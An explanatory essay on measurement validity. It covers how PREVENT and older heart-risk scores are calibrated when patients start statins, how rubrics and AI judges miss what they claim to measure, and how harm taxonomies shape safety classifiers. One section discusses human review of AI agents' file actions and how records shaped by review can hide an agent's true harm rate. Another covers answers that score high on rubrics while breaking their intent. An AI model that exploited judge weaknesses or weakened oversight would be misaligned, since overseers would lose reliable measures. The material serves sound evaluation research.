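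These are changes to the inputs and the data, so they could have improved the ranking, but they did not in at least one American cohort. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,098 participants in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis and found a ranking index of 0.730 for the old equations and 0.727 for PREVENT. Calibration improved greatly. Across the four risk categories, observed events were between 50 and 64 per cent of what the old equations predicted, and between 81 and 115 per cent of what PREVENT predicted.

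Better calibration caused a problem because the treatment threshold stayed the same. Doctors had been recommending statins to patients with a predicted risk of at least 7.5 per cent. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, calculated both the old and new scores for 50,123 primary care patients in Nashville. The new score lowered mean predicted risk from 7.5 to 3.6 per cent without any change in the patients' health. Among the 36,430 patients who were not taking a statin, the number who qualified for one fell from 9,541 to 2,079, a drop of 78.2 per cent.

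The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (March 2026) lowered the treatment thresholds to go with the new score. Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that doctors should now recommend treatment from a ten-year risk of 5 per cent, and may reasonably offer it between 3 and 5 per cent after discussing it with the patient. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* gives three reasons: PREVENT's estimates are 40 to 50 per cent lower than the old ones, a 3 per cent threshold makes about as many people eligible for consideration as 5 per cent did under the old score, and trials found that statins do more good than harm from a risk of 3 per cent. Only the trial evidence is a reason to treat anyone. Keeping the number of eligible people steady does not show that the old number was right.

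PREVENT does more than rescale the old score. It ranks people differently, though about equally well, so no threshold selects exactly the same patients as before. Wright and colleagues found that a 3 per cent threshold on PREVENT would make 27.5 per cent more untreated patients eligible than the old score did at 7.5 per cent. Eligibility would rise by 32.7 per cent for white patients but fall by 4.7 per cent for Black patients. It would rise by 53.7 per cent for women and 5.0 per cent for men. Wright and colleagues had no data on later heart attacks, so they can't tell which of these shifts are corrections and which are new errors.

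Saldivar Murphy and colleagues did have data on outcomes. The new score and thresholds together reduced the share of participants with a statin recommendation from 55.2 to 50.4 per cent; 506 people lost the recommendation and 215 gained it. Of the 506, 25 (4.9 per cent) had a heart attack or stroke within about ten years, which the researchers consider a modest number. That rate is also almost exactly the level of risk at which the guideline now starts recommending statins, so the decision for these patients was close. Most of them, 452, were in the 3 to 5 per cent risk band, where a doctor can still offer the drug.

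The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more American adults are eligible for statins under the new guideline. This looks like the opposite of what Saldivar Murphy and colleagues found, mainly because the target changed. They counted only recommendations based on ten-year risk, whereas the guideline also allows statins for people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is low but whose thirty-year risk is 10 per cent or more. Middle-aged adults in this group account for the largest part of the increase.

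A correction that makes a score more accurate for the average patient can make it less accurate for a minority. People with HIV have 1.5 to 2 times the usual risk of cardiovascular disease, and earlier studies had found that the Pooled Cohort Equations underestimated it. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations*, Durstenfeld, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) calculated that PREVENT would cut this group's median predicted risk from 7.7 to 3.3 per cent. They had no outcome data, but if the old score was too low, one less than half as high is very likely worse. The new guideline addresses this outside the equation by listing HIV among the conditions in which treatment helps even at lower risk.

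### Risk with treatment or without it

PREVENT's lower numbers may also mean something different. Many people in recent medical records started a statin after their risk factors were measured, which prevented some of their heart attacks. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, separate two quantities that both go by the name of risk. Let x stand for a patient's risk factors today and Y for whether an event follows within ten years:

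$$E[Y \mid x] \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[Y(\text{no statin}) \mid x]$$

A patient's ten-year risk can mean the event rate among similar people under whatever care they happened to get, or the rate if none of them took a statin in those ten years. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs the second rate, but a model fitted to ordinary records estimates something close to the first. A doctor who relies on that model may reassure a patient that the risk is low when it was low partly because similar patients took the drug.

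Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, looked for this effect in 193,885 members of a Californian health plan who had not taken a statin in the previous two years. Over the following decade, 49 per cent collected at least one statin prescription. Among people with a PREVENT risk between 7.5 and 10 per cent, the average predicted risk was 8.6 per cent and the actual event rate was 8.1 per cent. But the rate was 13.5 per cent among those who never took a statin and 6.1 per cent among those who did. Lee and colleagues concluded that PREVENT underestimates untreated risk, that the Pooled Cohort Equations come closer to it, and that relying on PREVENT alone could leave high-risk people without treatment.

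The comparison has a flaw in its timing. Lee and colleagues classed people as statin users if they collected a prescription before their follow-up ended, and a heart attack ended follow-up. A woman who had a heart attack in the third month went into the "never" group even if she would have started a statin in the second year. Everyone in the statin group had, by definition, reached their first prescription without a heart attack.

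A simple calculation shows roughly how large the distortion could be. Take 1,000 people in this band, with the observed risk of 8.1 per cent, and suppose that statins have no effect. Lee's counts imply that about 732 of them will be classed as users. If first prescriptions and heart attacks both occur at steady rates, about 44 of the 81 events happen before the person has started a statin. All 44 belong to the 268 people in the "never" group, a rate of 16 per cent. The other 37 are spread over the 732 users, a rate of 5 per cent.

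| Event rate in the 7.5–10% band | Never took a statin | Took a statin |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Lee and colleagues | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Useless statins, started at a steady rate | 16% | 5% |
| Useless statins, half of users starting at once | 13% | 6% |

The last row allows for the fact that many people probably start soon after a cholesterol test, and it nearly reproduces the reported figures. Statins do work, so the true explanation must be more complicated. Sicker people are more likely to get a prescription, which raises the rate among users. Sperrin and colleagues point to another bias, that people who remain untreated for years are often those whose health stayed good, which lowers the rate in the "never" group. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that users and non-users differ, but the timing problem would exist even if they didn't. A gap of this size is therefore poor evidence that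 PREVENT is wrong. (The figure for the next band down, 8.2 per cent among people who never took a statin, lies outside its own confidence interval of 8.6 to 9.9. The event counts imply about 9.2.)

Trials give a better idea of what untreated risk could be. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) uses a 25 per cent reduction in risk, taken from meta-analyses of statin trials. If everyone in the band had taken a statin for the full ten years with that benefit, dividing the observed rate by 0.75 would give the untreated rate. But more than a quarter of the band never took one, and only 11 per cent of users in the whole study were covered for more than 80 per cent of the time, so the result is a generous upper limit.

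| Band 7.5–10% | Average prediction | Observed, everyone | Observed, never took a statin | Upper limit without statins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |

On these figures, PREVENT underestimates risk for untreated people by at most about two percentage points, and may be about right. The Pooled Cohort Equations overestimate it by nearly three points or more. Their prediction of 8.7 per cent is close to the "never" group's observed rate of 8.3 per cent, but apparently only because both figures are too high. Lee and colleagues are right that doctors should know which risk a score predicts, but their data do not justify going back to the Pooled Cohort Equations.

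Xu and colleagues built the trial result into the model. They fitted risk equations to the records of 1.7 million British patients, assuming that starting a statin cut risk by 25 per cent from the date of the first prescription. This raised the average estimated ten-year risk for men of 65 from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent. At the British treatment threshold of 10 per cent, the share of men who qualified rose only from 55.6 to 57.1 per cent. Only about one man in six and one woman in eight had started a statin, so the correction would be larger in a population like Lee's.

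Sperrin and colleagues instead reweighted their patients so that, at each point in time, those who started a statin resembled those who did not. In another large set of British records, this raised the share of patients above the 10 per cent threshold from 22.6 to 26.2 per cent. The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the decision to treat. In their model, statins reduced the odds of disease by only about 10 per cent, much less than in trials. Some of the shortfall could be because patients stopped taking the pills, but the weighting probably also failed to remove all the differences between the two groups. A simpler option is to stop counting patients when they start treatment, but *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* warns that this assumes the decision to start is unrelated to their health.

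Both methods estimate risk without the drug instead of risk under usual care. Ordinary recalibration cannot do this, because it fits a and b to outcomes that treatment has altered.

### When oversight changes the outcomes

None of these studies is about supervising AI, but the same problem should arise wherever people train a risk score on the results of their own interventions. Suppose a company has AI agents that manage files, and human reviewers who can block an action before it runs. Out of 1,000 actions of one kind, 100 would delete something important, and the reviewers block 80 of those. The company's records contain the other 20 harmful deletions, so a well-calibrated score gives this kind of action a risk of 2 per cent.

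That forecast is correct as long as the reviewers stay. If a manager takes it to mean that the actions are safe enough to run without review, and removes the reviewers, the harm rate rises to 10 per cent. Recalibration makes this mistake more likely. If a score had given these actions 10 per cent from the start, it would look five times too high against the records. An engineer who fitted a and b to those records would then replace the number the manager needed with one that is correct only while the reviewers stay.

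Looking only at actions that nobody reviewed would repeat the problem in Lee's study. If reviewers work through a queue, an action that does damage in its first minute counts as unreviewed, and any action that reaches a reviewer has done no damage by then. That makes unreviewed actions look more dangerous than they are. If reviewers skip whatever looks harmless, unreviewed actions look less dangerous than they are.

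The company could run blocked actions on a copy of its files to see what they would have done. Where that isn't possible, it could borrow Xu's approach and measure the effect of review separately, for instance by planting harmful actions and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 80 per cent, 20 recorded deletions imply about 100 attempts. However, planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the estimate too high. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of the planted actions but only 80 per cent of the real ones, the company would estimate 400 attempts from the same 20 deletions instead of 100.

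Sperrin and colleagues note that using a prediction model is itself an intervention. Once reviewers use the score to choose which actions to check, they will block more of the high-scoring ones, and the next recalibration will lower those actions' scores. To tell whether the agents have become safer or the reviewers have been preventing harm, the company needs to record each action's score at the time, whether anyone intervened, and when.

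## Rubrics that judges agree on but that miss the quality they name

Cardiologists can check a risk score against later heart attacks, but no later event shows whether a chatbot's answer was helpful or an essay well organised. For work like this, developers write a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and have an AI judge apply it. They usually check the judge by testing whether it agrees with other judges or with people, but they can all agree and still miss the quality that the rubric names.

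### From a criterion to a reward

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, write the instrument as

$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r)$$

where p is the user's prompt, x is the response, r is the rubric and J is the judge model. Changing either the rubric or the judge produces a different instrument, so evidence for one pairing does not automatically carry over to another. Roy and colleagues imagine a shop's chatbot that fluently promises 60 days to return an item when the shop's policy allows 30. A judge with a rubric that says only "helpful, factual, and clear" may give this answer a high score. The fault could lie in the rubric, which doesn't mention the policy, or in the judge, which didn't check a fact that the word "factual" already covers.

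Most rubrics have several criteria, and software combines the verdicts. In an open-source toolkit that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe, the judge considers each criterion in a separate call. Its verdict v is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion has a weight w, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

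with any negative result raised to zero. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for explaining what to do next and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that does all three scores 4/8, or 0.5. A harmless but incomplete answer that only explains what to do next scores 3/8, or 0.375. The dangerous answer wins even if the judge gets every verdict right, because the weights let good points make up for the unsafe dose.

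A benchmark averages such scores over many prompts, so a flawed criterion makes it mismeasure a model's quality. Developers also use the scores as rewards in training, which strengthens whatever behaviour raises them, so a flawed criterion can also change how the model behaves.

### How human markers use rubrics

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that people's ratings of a man's intelligence, industry and technical skill were highly correlated. He concluded that a general feeling about the man influenced every rating, and named this the halo effect. It probably also explains why the schoolchildren could hardly tell honest classmates from hard-working ones.

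A rubric's design can produce similar scores across criteria, the same pattern as the halo effect that separate criteria are supposed to counter. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a story-writing test that about 87,000 Western Australian pupils took each year. Markers scored nine criteria, most of them from 0 to 7. The totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27 because many pupils got nearly the same score on every criterion. About 55 per cent of pupils had at most two scores that differed from the rest.

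The researchers suspected a halo effect, so they had each marker score only one criterion, but the pattern remained. They then looked for overlap in the wording of the criteria. For example, a story with a beginning and a complication earned 2 for form, and almost any such story also had the two connected ideas that earned 2 for organisation. Rewriting the wording helped only a little. Humphry and Heldsinger concluded that the main cause was giving most criteria the same number of levels, whether or not markers could tell that many apart. A new rubric, based on about 100 real scripts, had seven levels for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. The bunching disappeared and did not return in the next three years.

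This doesn't prove that the number of levels caused the original problem, because the new rubric also replaced several criteria. The smoother totals are also weak evidence that markers had begun to judge each criterion separately, since equal scores pile up at multiples of nine only when the criteria share a scale. Better evidence for the totals is their correlation of 0.92 with a ranking based on direct comparisons between pairs of scripts. Reliability would not have revealed the original problem. It was about 0.96 for the old rubric and 0.94 for the new one, and repeating one judgement nine times tends to inflate it.

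Markers also reward qualities that the rubric doesn't mention. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that most studies find correlations of .50 to .70 between an essay's length and its mark. Researchers disagree about whether this is a bias, since a writer needs some space to develop an argument, and writing at length in a foreign language is partly a skill in itself.

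Developers built automated essay scorers to reproduce human marks, so the scorers learned to give longer essays higher marks too. In one study that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, a formula that used only the number of words and its square explained 53 per cent of the variance in human marks. In another, standard versions of e-rater, a commercial scorer, gave length even more weight than human markers did. To the extent that length is irrelevant to good writing, e-rater amplified the markers' bias.

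### AI judges as markers

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them mark English essays. On the Portuguese essays, all 12 did about equally well on the usual test, correlation with the human marks (.47 to .56). Yet their average marks differed by up to 219 points, which a correlation, like the ranking index for heart scores, does not measure. On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges were 15 to 33 per cent of the scale apart, depending on the task, while two trained human markers differed by about 1 per cent. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but by a fairer measure the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'.

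Every judge had the same rubric, so these differences are an additional failure. They can also appear suddenly, as when Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 and the average mark for the same essays fell by 133 points. Marking each essay repeatedly made a judge's scores more stable but not more accurate. Recalibrating the judges on 100 human-marked essays reduced their typical error only from 191 to 160 points.

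Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the judges showed more halo than trained people, and scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo. Separate calls should help when a judge's general impression influences every score, but they can't help much when two criteria describe nearly the same thing, as in the Australian rubric.

Close agreement with human scores on a criterion may be weak evidence that a model is measuring that criterion. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports that when language models gave a piece of writing only an overall mark, that mark sometimes tracked human scores for a specific aspect better than the models' own scores for that aspect. Campbell and Fiske would have called this convergent evidence without discriminant evidence.

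A small Korean study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), suggests how a rubric can come to favour what is easy to agree on. Three undergraduates marked 6 essays by students and 24 by language models. The models' essays earned higher totals because they did better on organisation and formal features. The student essays came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, but the markers agreed only weakly on those criteria. If the rubric's designers kept only the criteria with high agreement, the rubric would become more reliable but would no longer measure creativity or natural phrasing, which are part of good writing.

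### Four tests of a rubric

Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing general-purpose rubrics, five from earlier research and one of their own, which shares the name PReMISE. They tested the rubrics in four ways:

- Structural adequacy: whether each criterion covers a single behaviour and is concrete enough to apply.
- Reliability: whether scores stay the same across judges, repeated runs and rewordings of the rubric.
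- Preference fit: whether the rubric captures what people prefer, for example by helping a judge predict which of two answers they chose.
- Adversarial robustness: how often an answer scores high while violating what the criterion is meant to require.

The table shows one result from each of the last three tests. Agreement is on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A high score is at least 7 out of 10.

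| Rubric source | Agreement between judges | Test answers that scored high but broke the criterion's intent | Human preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |

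No source of rubrics was best on every test, and agreement between judges poorly predicted the other results. Judges using the Inverse CAI rubrics agreed well, but more than half of the test answers fooled them. Judges agreed least when using the Auto-Rubric criteria, which were the hardest to fool and the best at predicting preferences. However, a typical Auto-Rubric criterion applied to only 3 per cent of prompts in the one dataset where the researchers measured this, so most of the rubric was irrelevant to any given answer.

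Roy and colleagues then repaired their own rubrics. They gave a language model examples of answers that a criterion had scored wrongly, and it proposed edits, such as stating when the criterion applies or replacing an abstract word with something observable. They accepted an edit only if it made the criterion harder to exploit without reducing agreement in a development sample. In the final test, the share of answers that scored high while violating the criterion's intent fell from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. Agreement (0.531 before, 0.519 after) and accuracy at predicting preferences (65.0 per cent before, 64.9 after) hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only those two measures would have missed the improvement.

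The exact shares are uncertain because another language model decided which answers broke the intent. Human annotators confirmed 72.7 per cent of the violations it reported. If that rate was the same before and after the repair, the confirmed share would have fallen from about 34 to about 26 per cent, still a clear improvement.

### When a verdict should change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test validity more directly. They argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and must change its verdict when an edit changes the construct. If x is a text and T(x) is the edited version, the two rates are

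$$S = P[J(x) = J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that preserve the construct}$$

$$R = P[J(x) \neq J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that change it}$$

The construct is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Changing "some" to "all" makes a claim broader, and deleting "may" makes it stronger. Reordering the clauses or making the tone more formal should make no difference.

A language model wrote the edits, and three human annotators labelled their effect on the claim in 478 pairs of sentences. The annotators didn't know which version was the original, and any two of them agreed about 85 per cent of the time. The final test used 246 edits that most annotators said changed the construct and 96 that most said preserved it. The seven judges gave graded scores, which the researchers turned into verdicts using a cut-off chosen for each judge to keep S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was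 0.945 and R was only 0.319.

S does not determine R because the two rates are measured on separate sets of edits. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues show that every combination in between is also possible. For any probabilities s and r, they define a judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after a preserving edit and changes it with probability r after a construct-changing edit. Its two rates are s and r, so no general rule can link them.

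For any one judge, moving the cut-off can raise one rate and lower the other, so the researchers compared judges at similar values of S. R still varied widely. Nemotron 3 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash both had an S of 0.906, but their R values were 0.447 and 0.245.

The judges were somewhat sensitive to the construct, changing their verdicts after 32 per cent of the edits that mattered, compared with 5.5 per cent of those that didn't. Some of the missed edits may have moved a judge's score without taking it past the cut-off. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561, and stronger models may do better.

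The average S of 0.945, however, is probably too favorable. The researchers had planned to include edits that only made a text longer, but dropped them because annotators disagreed too often about whether such edits changed the claim. The result therefore doesn't cover length, which human markers and automated scorers are best known for rewarding.

Judges noticed broader claims more often than stronger ones (0.383 against 0.262), and caught a deleted hedge such as "may" only 21 per cent of the time. Annotators agreed about equally well on both kinds of edit, so the difference seems to come from the judges and not from an unclear construct. Chen and colleagues also state in their abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but they have not yet run that experiment.

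### Labels that appearance can predict

Judges can miss so much and still look good because developers often validate them against labels that partly reflect an answer's appearance. Using five public label sets, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features of the answers, including length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. In four of the sets, people or the sets' designers had marked one of two answers as better. The predictors picked the marked answer between 54.7 per cent (RM-Bench) and 67.4 per cent (MT-Bench) of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This range excludes the fifth set, which has ratings instead of pairs. The predictors may also have picked up a little of the content, because character sequences can include parts of words.

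Such clues are hard to remove. In one set, RewardBench, the designers limited the length of the better answer to keep length from revealing which answer was better. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues propose reporting how much room a label set leaves for a judge to show more than this:

$$\text{validation power} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}}$$

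Here a is agreement with the labels, for people and for the best surface predictor. If people agree with a set's labels 80 per cent of the time and a surface predictor reaches 67, the difference is only 13 points. A judge that scores 70 per cent on such a set has shown very little. (The researchers also correct both figures for chance, which this example leaves out.)

The MT-Bench labels are human votes. If the voters preferred longer answers merely because they were longer, a judge that learns to match their votes picks up the same bias, as e-rater did. But if the longer answers were better, length is a useful clue to quality. Chen and colleagues could not tell which was the case.

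### What physicians agree on in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores chatbots on about 5,000 health conversations. GPT-4.1 judges whether answers meet criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. To check the judge, physicians also decided whether answers met 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with one another 55 to 75 per cent of the time, and that the judge agreed with physicians about as often. The judge's macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.709 out of 1.

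Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts and found that physicians agreed on 77.5 per cent of cases. This is slightly above the top of the other range, probably because the two figures summarise agreement differently. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because physicians said "met" 77 per cent of the time. Two physicians who gave that answer at random, at that rate, would agree on about 65 per cent of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians therefore score only about 0.36. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance, although Caban selected the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not be typical.

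Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4 per cent of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 per cent. They treat the remaining 81.8 per cent mostly as noise in physicians' judgement of particular cases. But their model had no term for the case itself, so this remainder also includes real differences between answers that met a criterion and answers that didn't.

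More usefully, Borgohain and Mariathas found that when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians would disagree were about 2.5 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Filling in the missing context should therefore reduce disagreement, though only slightly, because this kind of uncertainty explained about 3 per cent of the variance. They also cite Mutisya and others, who suggest that relying on expert opinion instead of published clinical guidelines may increase disagreement. That criticism would apply even if physicians agreed perfectly, because they can share an outdated opinion.

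Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a classifier on the text of HealthBench criteria, without the conversations or answers, and it predicted an AI judge's verdicts better than chance. The same happened with ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research reports. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this is less damaging than it sounds. The physicians' verdicts also depended partly on the criterion, so the same kind of classifier could probably predict them to some extent.

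Their other experiments are more worrying. They had a language model write one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it, then checked whether the judge's verdicts differed in the right way. This happened in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8 per cent of cases when one model had written the answer and 32.2 per cent when another had.

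The second test is weak because a verdict shouldn't always change when a criterion is reversed. An answer that doesn't mention diuretics fails both "recommends a diuretic" and "advises against diuretics". The first test avoids this problem, but a small model wrote the answers and may sometimes have failed to produce a real violation. The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the results are a good reason to test other judges the same way but are weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 performed.

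### What can be repaired by editing

A vague or incomplete criterion would mislead a human marker too, so the failure it causes is inherited. An AI judge can add failures of its own, such as marking too severely or overlooking a missing "may". Developers can look for the source of a failure by changing either the rubric or the judge and keeping the other fixed. If a problem appears with one judge but not another, the judge is the likely cause. If it appears with every judge, the rubric may be the cause, or the judges may share a habit from similar training data. Having people apply the same rubric helps to separate these explanations, unless people share the habit too.

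The best argument for rubrics is that anyone can read them. The network that predicted knee pain from X-rays used a signal that nobody could name, so radiologists could not check or correct it. The Australian researchers could find and change the overlapping sentences in their rubric, and the country's national writing test later adopted the new version. Because HealthBench's criteria and physician verdicts are public, outsiders could discover that missing context was causing disagreement. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that giving each criterion its own verdict shows which ones are unreliable, while a single score would hide this. Their software makes the judge give a reason for each verdict, though they warn that these reasons are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

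Editing a rubric's text works best on inherited failures. A clearer criterion can also make up for some of a judge's habits, for example by including an instruction to compare the hedges in a claim with the evidence, but only a test like the one by Chen and colleagues would show whether the judge follows it. Roy and colleagues have not yet tried their repaired rubrics as training rewards. By their own count, more than a third of their test answers still scored high while violating the criterion's intent, and a model trained on those scores would be rewarded for producing more such answers.

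## Harm taxonomies as the categories of safety classifiers and benchmarks

Developers also have to decide which answers a chatbot should never give. Most start from a harm taxonomy, a list of categories such as hate and self-harm with a definition of each. Annotators use the list to label examples, and a safety classifier, or guard model, learns to reproduce their labels. Benchmarks use the same kind of list to count a chatbot's harmful answers. Several systems have used a list from the nonprofit MLCommons, and its categories changed as it passed between them.

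### Twelve hazards and one grade

MLCommons's safety benchmark, AILuminate, tests a chatbot with 12,000 prompts designed to draw out bad answers, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards. Five can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas, and suicide or self-harm. Another five are nonviolent crime, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The last two are sexual content and specialised advice. A panel of language models classifies each answer as breaking the rules or not, and the share of violations determines the chatbot's grade, from Poor to Excellent.

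Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that companies, researchers and regulators need a common language for minimum safety requirements. Their taxonomy covers hazardous content and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". They define a hazard as a possible source of harm, and risk as the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences.

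The benchmark's score does not measure how severe the unacceptable answers are. Suppose one chatbot gives 60 unacceptable answers, all because it told people where to vote without adding a disclaimer, and another gives 60 that are all instructions for making nerve gas. Both score 0.5 per cent and get the same overall grade, although their grades for individual hazards would differ. The score also does not estimate how often users will see such answers, because the prompts cover the hazards evenly instead of reflecting what people ask.

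Even so, the designers intend the overall grade to help non-experts answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" That use needs its own evidence, as Kane would insist. Every grade except Excellent is relative to a reference score set by the two best small open models. A chatbot that breaks the rules 1 per cent of the time gets Good if the reference score is also 1 per cent. If better small models bring the reference down to 0.5 per cent, the same chatbot drops to Fair even though its answers haven't changed. This puts pressure on developers to keep improving, but the grade doesn't show whether 1 per cent is safe enough.

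The grades for individual hazards have a different weakness. The benchmark counts a bad answer under the hazard of the prompt, so if a chatbot answers a defamation prompt with instructions for fraud, its defamation grade falls. Annotators decided only whether an answer broke any rule, not which one. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest classifying the answers themselves by hazard in a later version.

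The gap between a labelling rule and the harm it is meant to capture is clearest for specialised advice. Annotators check whether medical, legal, financial or electoral advice carries a disclaimer, and are instructed to ignore whether the advice is true. A response that gives the wrong dose can therefore pass if it includes a reminder to consult a doctor, while one that gives the correct dose fails without it. Annotators can probably agree more easily on whether a disclaimer is present than on whether medical advice is correct, so the rule may well make the labels more reliable. The benchmark's designers list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards it does not test.

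### The list in other hands

Meta's Llama Guard 3, a guard model for prompts and answers, uses categories that closely follow the MLCommons list. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) note in *AEGIS2.0* that Meta has not released the model's training data. Outsiders can therefore compare the names of the categories, but not the examples used to train the model to recognize them.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) wanted classifiers small enough to run without a graphics processor. They had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts and trained small models to reproduce the labels. They based their categories on the MLCommons hazard list because a public standard makes verdicts comparable across systems and gives other researchers something to cite. But they merged its twelve hazards into seven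 because some had too few examples and others were hard for a classifier to distinguish.

Merging categories limits which checks an operator can switch off. MLCommons treats sexual content as a hazard that depends on context, so a service for adults can leave it out of the test. The small classifiers put pornography, sexual crimes and child sexual abuse into one category. Their design gives child abuse material the maximum severity, but a verdict contains only the category's code and a score. An adult site therefore could not switch off the check for pornography without weakening the checks for sexual crimes and child sexual abuse.

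The merged list also has a category called harmful advice, which covers specialised advice and other harms that take the form of advice. Every model, including Llama Guard 3, found only about 14 per cent of the examples. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, because models of very different sizes failed in the same way, mostly by answering "safe".

They are probably right that size is not the problem, but some of the failures have a simpler explanation. Under the MLCommons rules, annotators judge answers and not prompts, whereas these classifiers judge prompts. For example, "How much ibuprofen can I take?" is a harmless question, and only an answer to it can lack a disclaimer. A classifier that calls such a prompt safe may be correct, even though the test data count the prompt as harmful.

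Cruz Filho and colleagues did not establish that the categories were valid for this new use. They made their test labels by translating other datasets' categories into their own seven, and they say they have not measured how well these labels match human judgement. They argue that a translation error would affect all models alike and leave the ranking unchanged, but the ranking might change if the test counts harmless questions as harmful, because a model that flags too much would get credit for it. On the AILuminate prompts, the small model with the highest score only weighted words and fragments of words, and it raised false alarms on 25 per cent of harmless prompts, more than any other model. The leading scores were too close together to prove that it gained from flagging too much.

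Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, adopted the list for an Arabic benchmark of 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. They say they chose it for compatibility with what other researchers use. They checked more than Cruz Filho's team did, with people reviewing whether each prompt could really lead to a harmful answer and then whether it fitted its category. They dropped specialised advice altogether because current guard models cannot reliably judge disclaimers, even though bad medical advice is no less dangerous in Arabic.

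These reviews tested whether the prompts fitted the categories, but not whether the categories suited the harms that Arabic speakers face. MLCommons wrote its rules in American English, in line with American cultural norms and without a public comment period. Abdelnasser and colleagues observe that religion, honour and social norms shape what is harmful in Arabic. Prompts that fitted none of the remaining eleven hazards went into a group called "Others", as did ten of the fourteen categories from one source dataset. The main average across hazards excludes this group.

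### What a shared list makes comparable

Despite these problems, there is a strong argument for a common list of categories. Cruz Filho and colleagues could not compare their classifiers with two other open guard models, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, because the categories did not match. If they had forced a match, the results would have depended on how they mapped the categories as much as on the models. Similarly, Abdelnasser and colleagues had to reconcile the different categories used in each of their Arabic datasets before they could combine the data.

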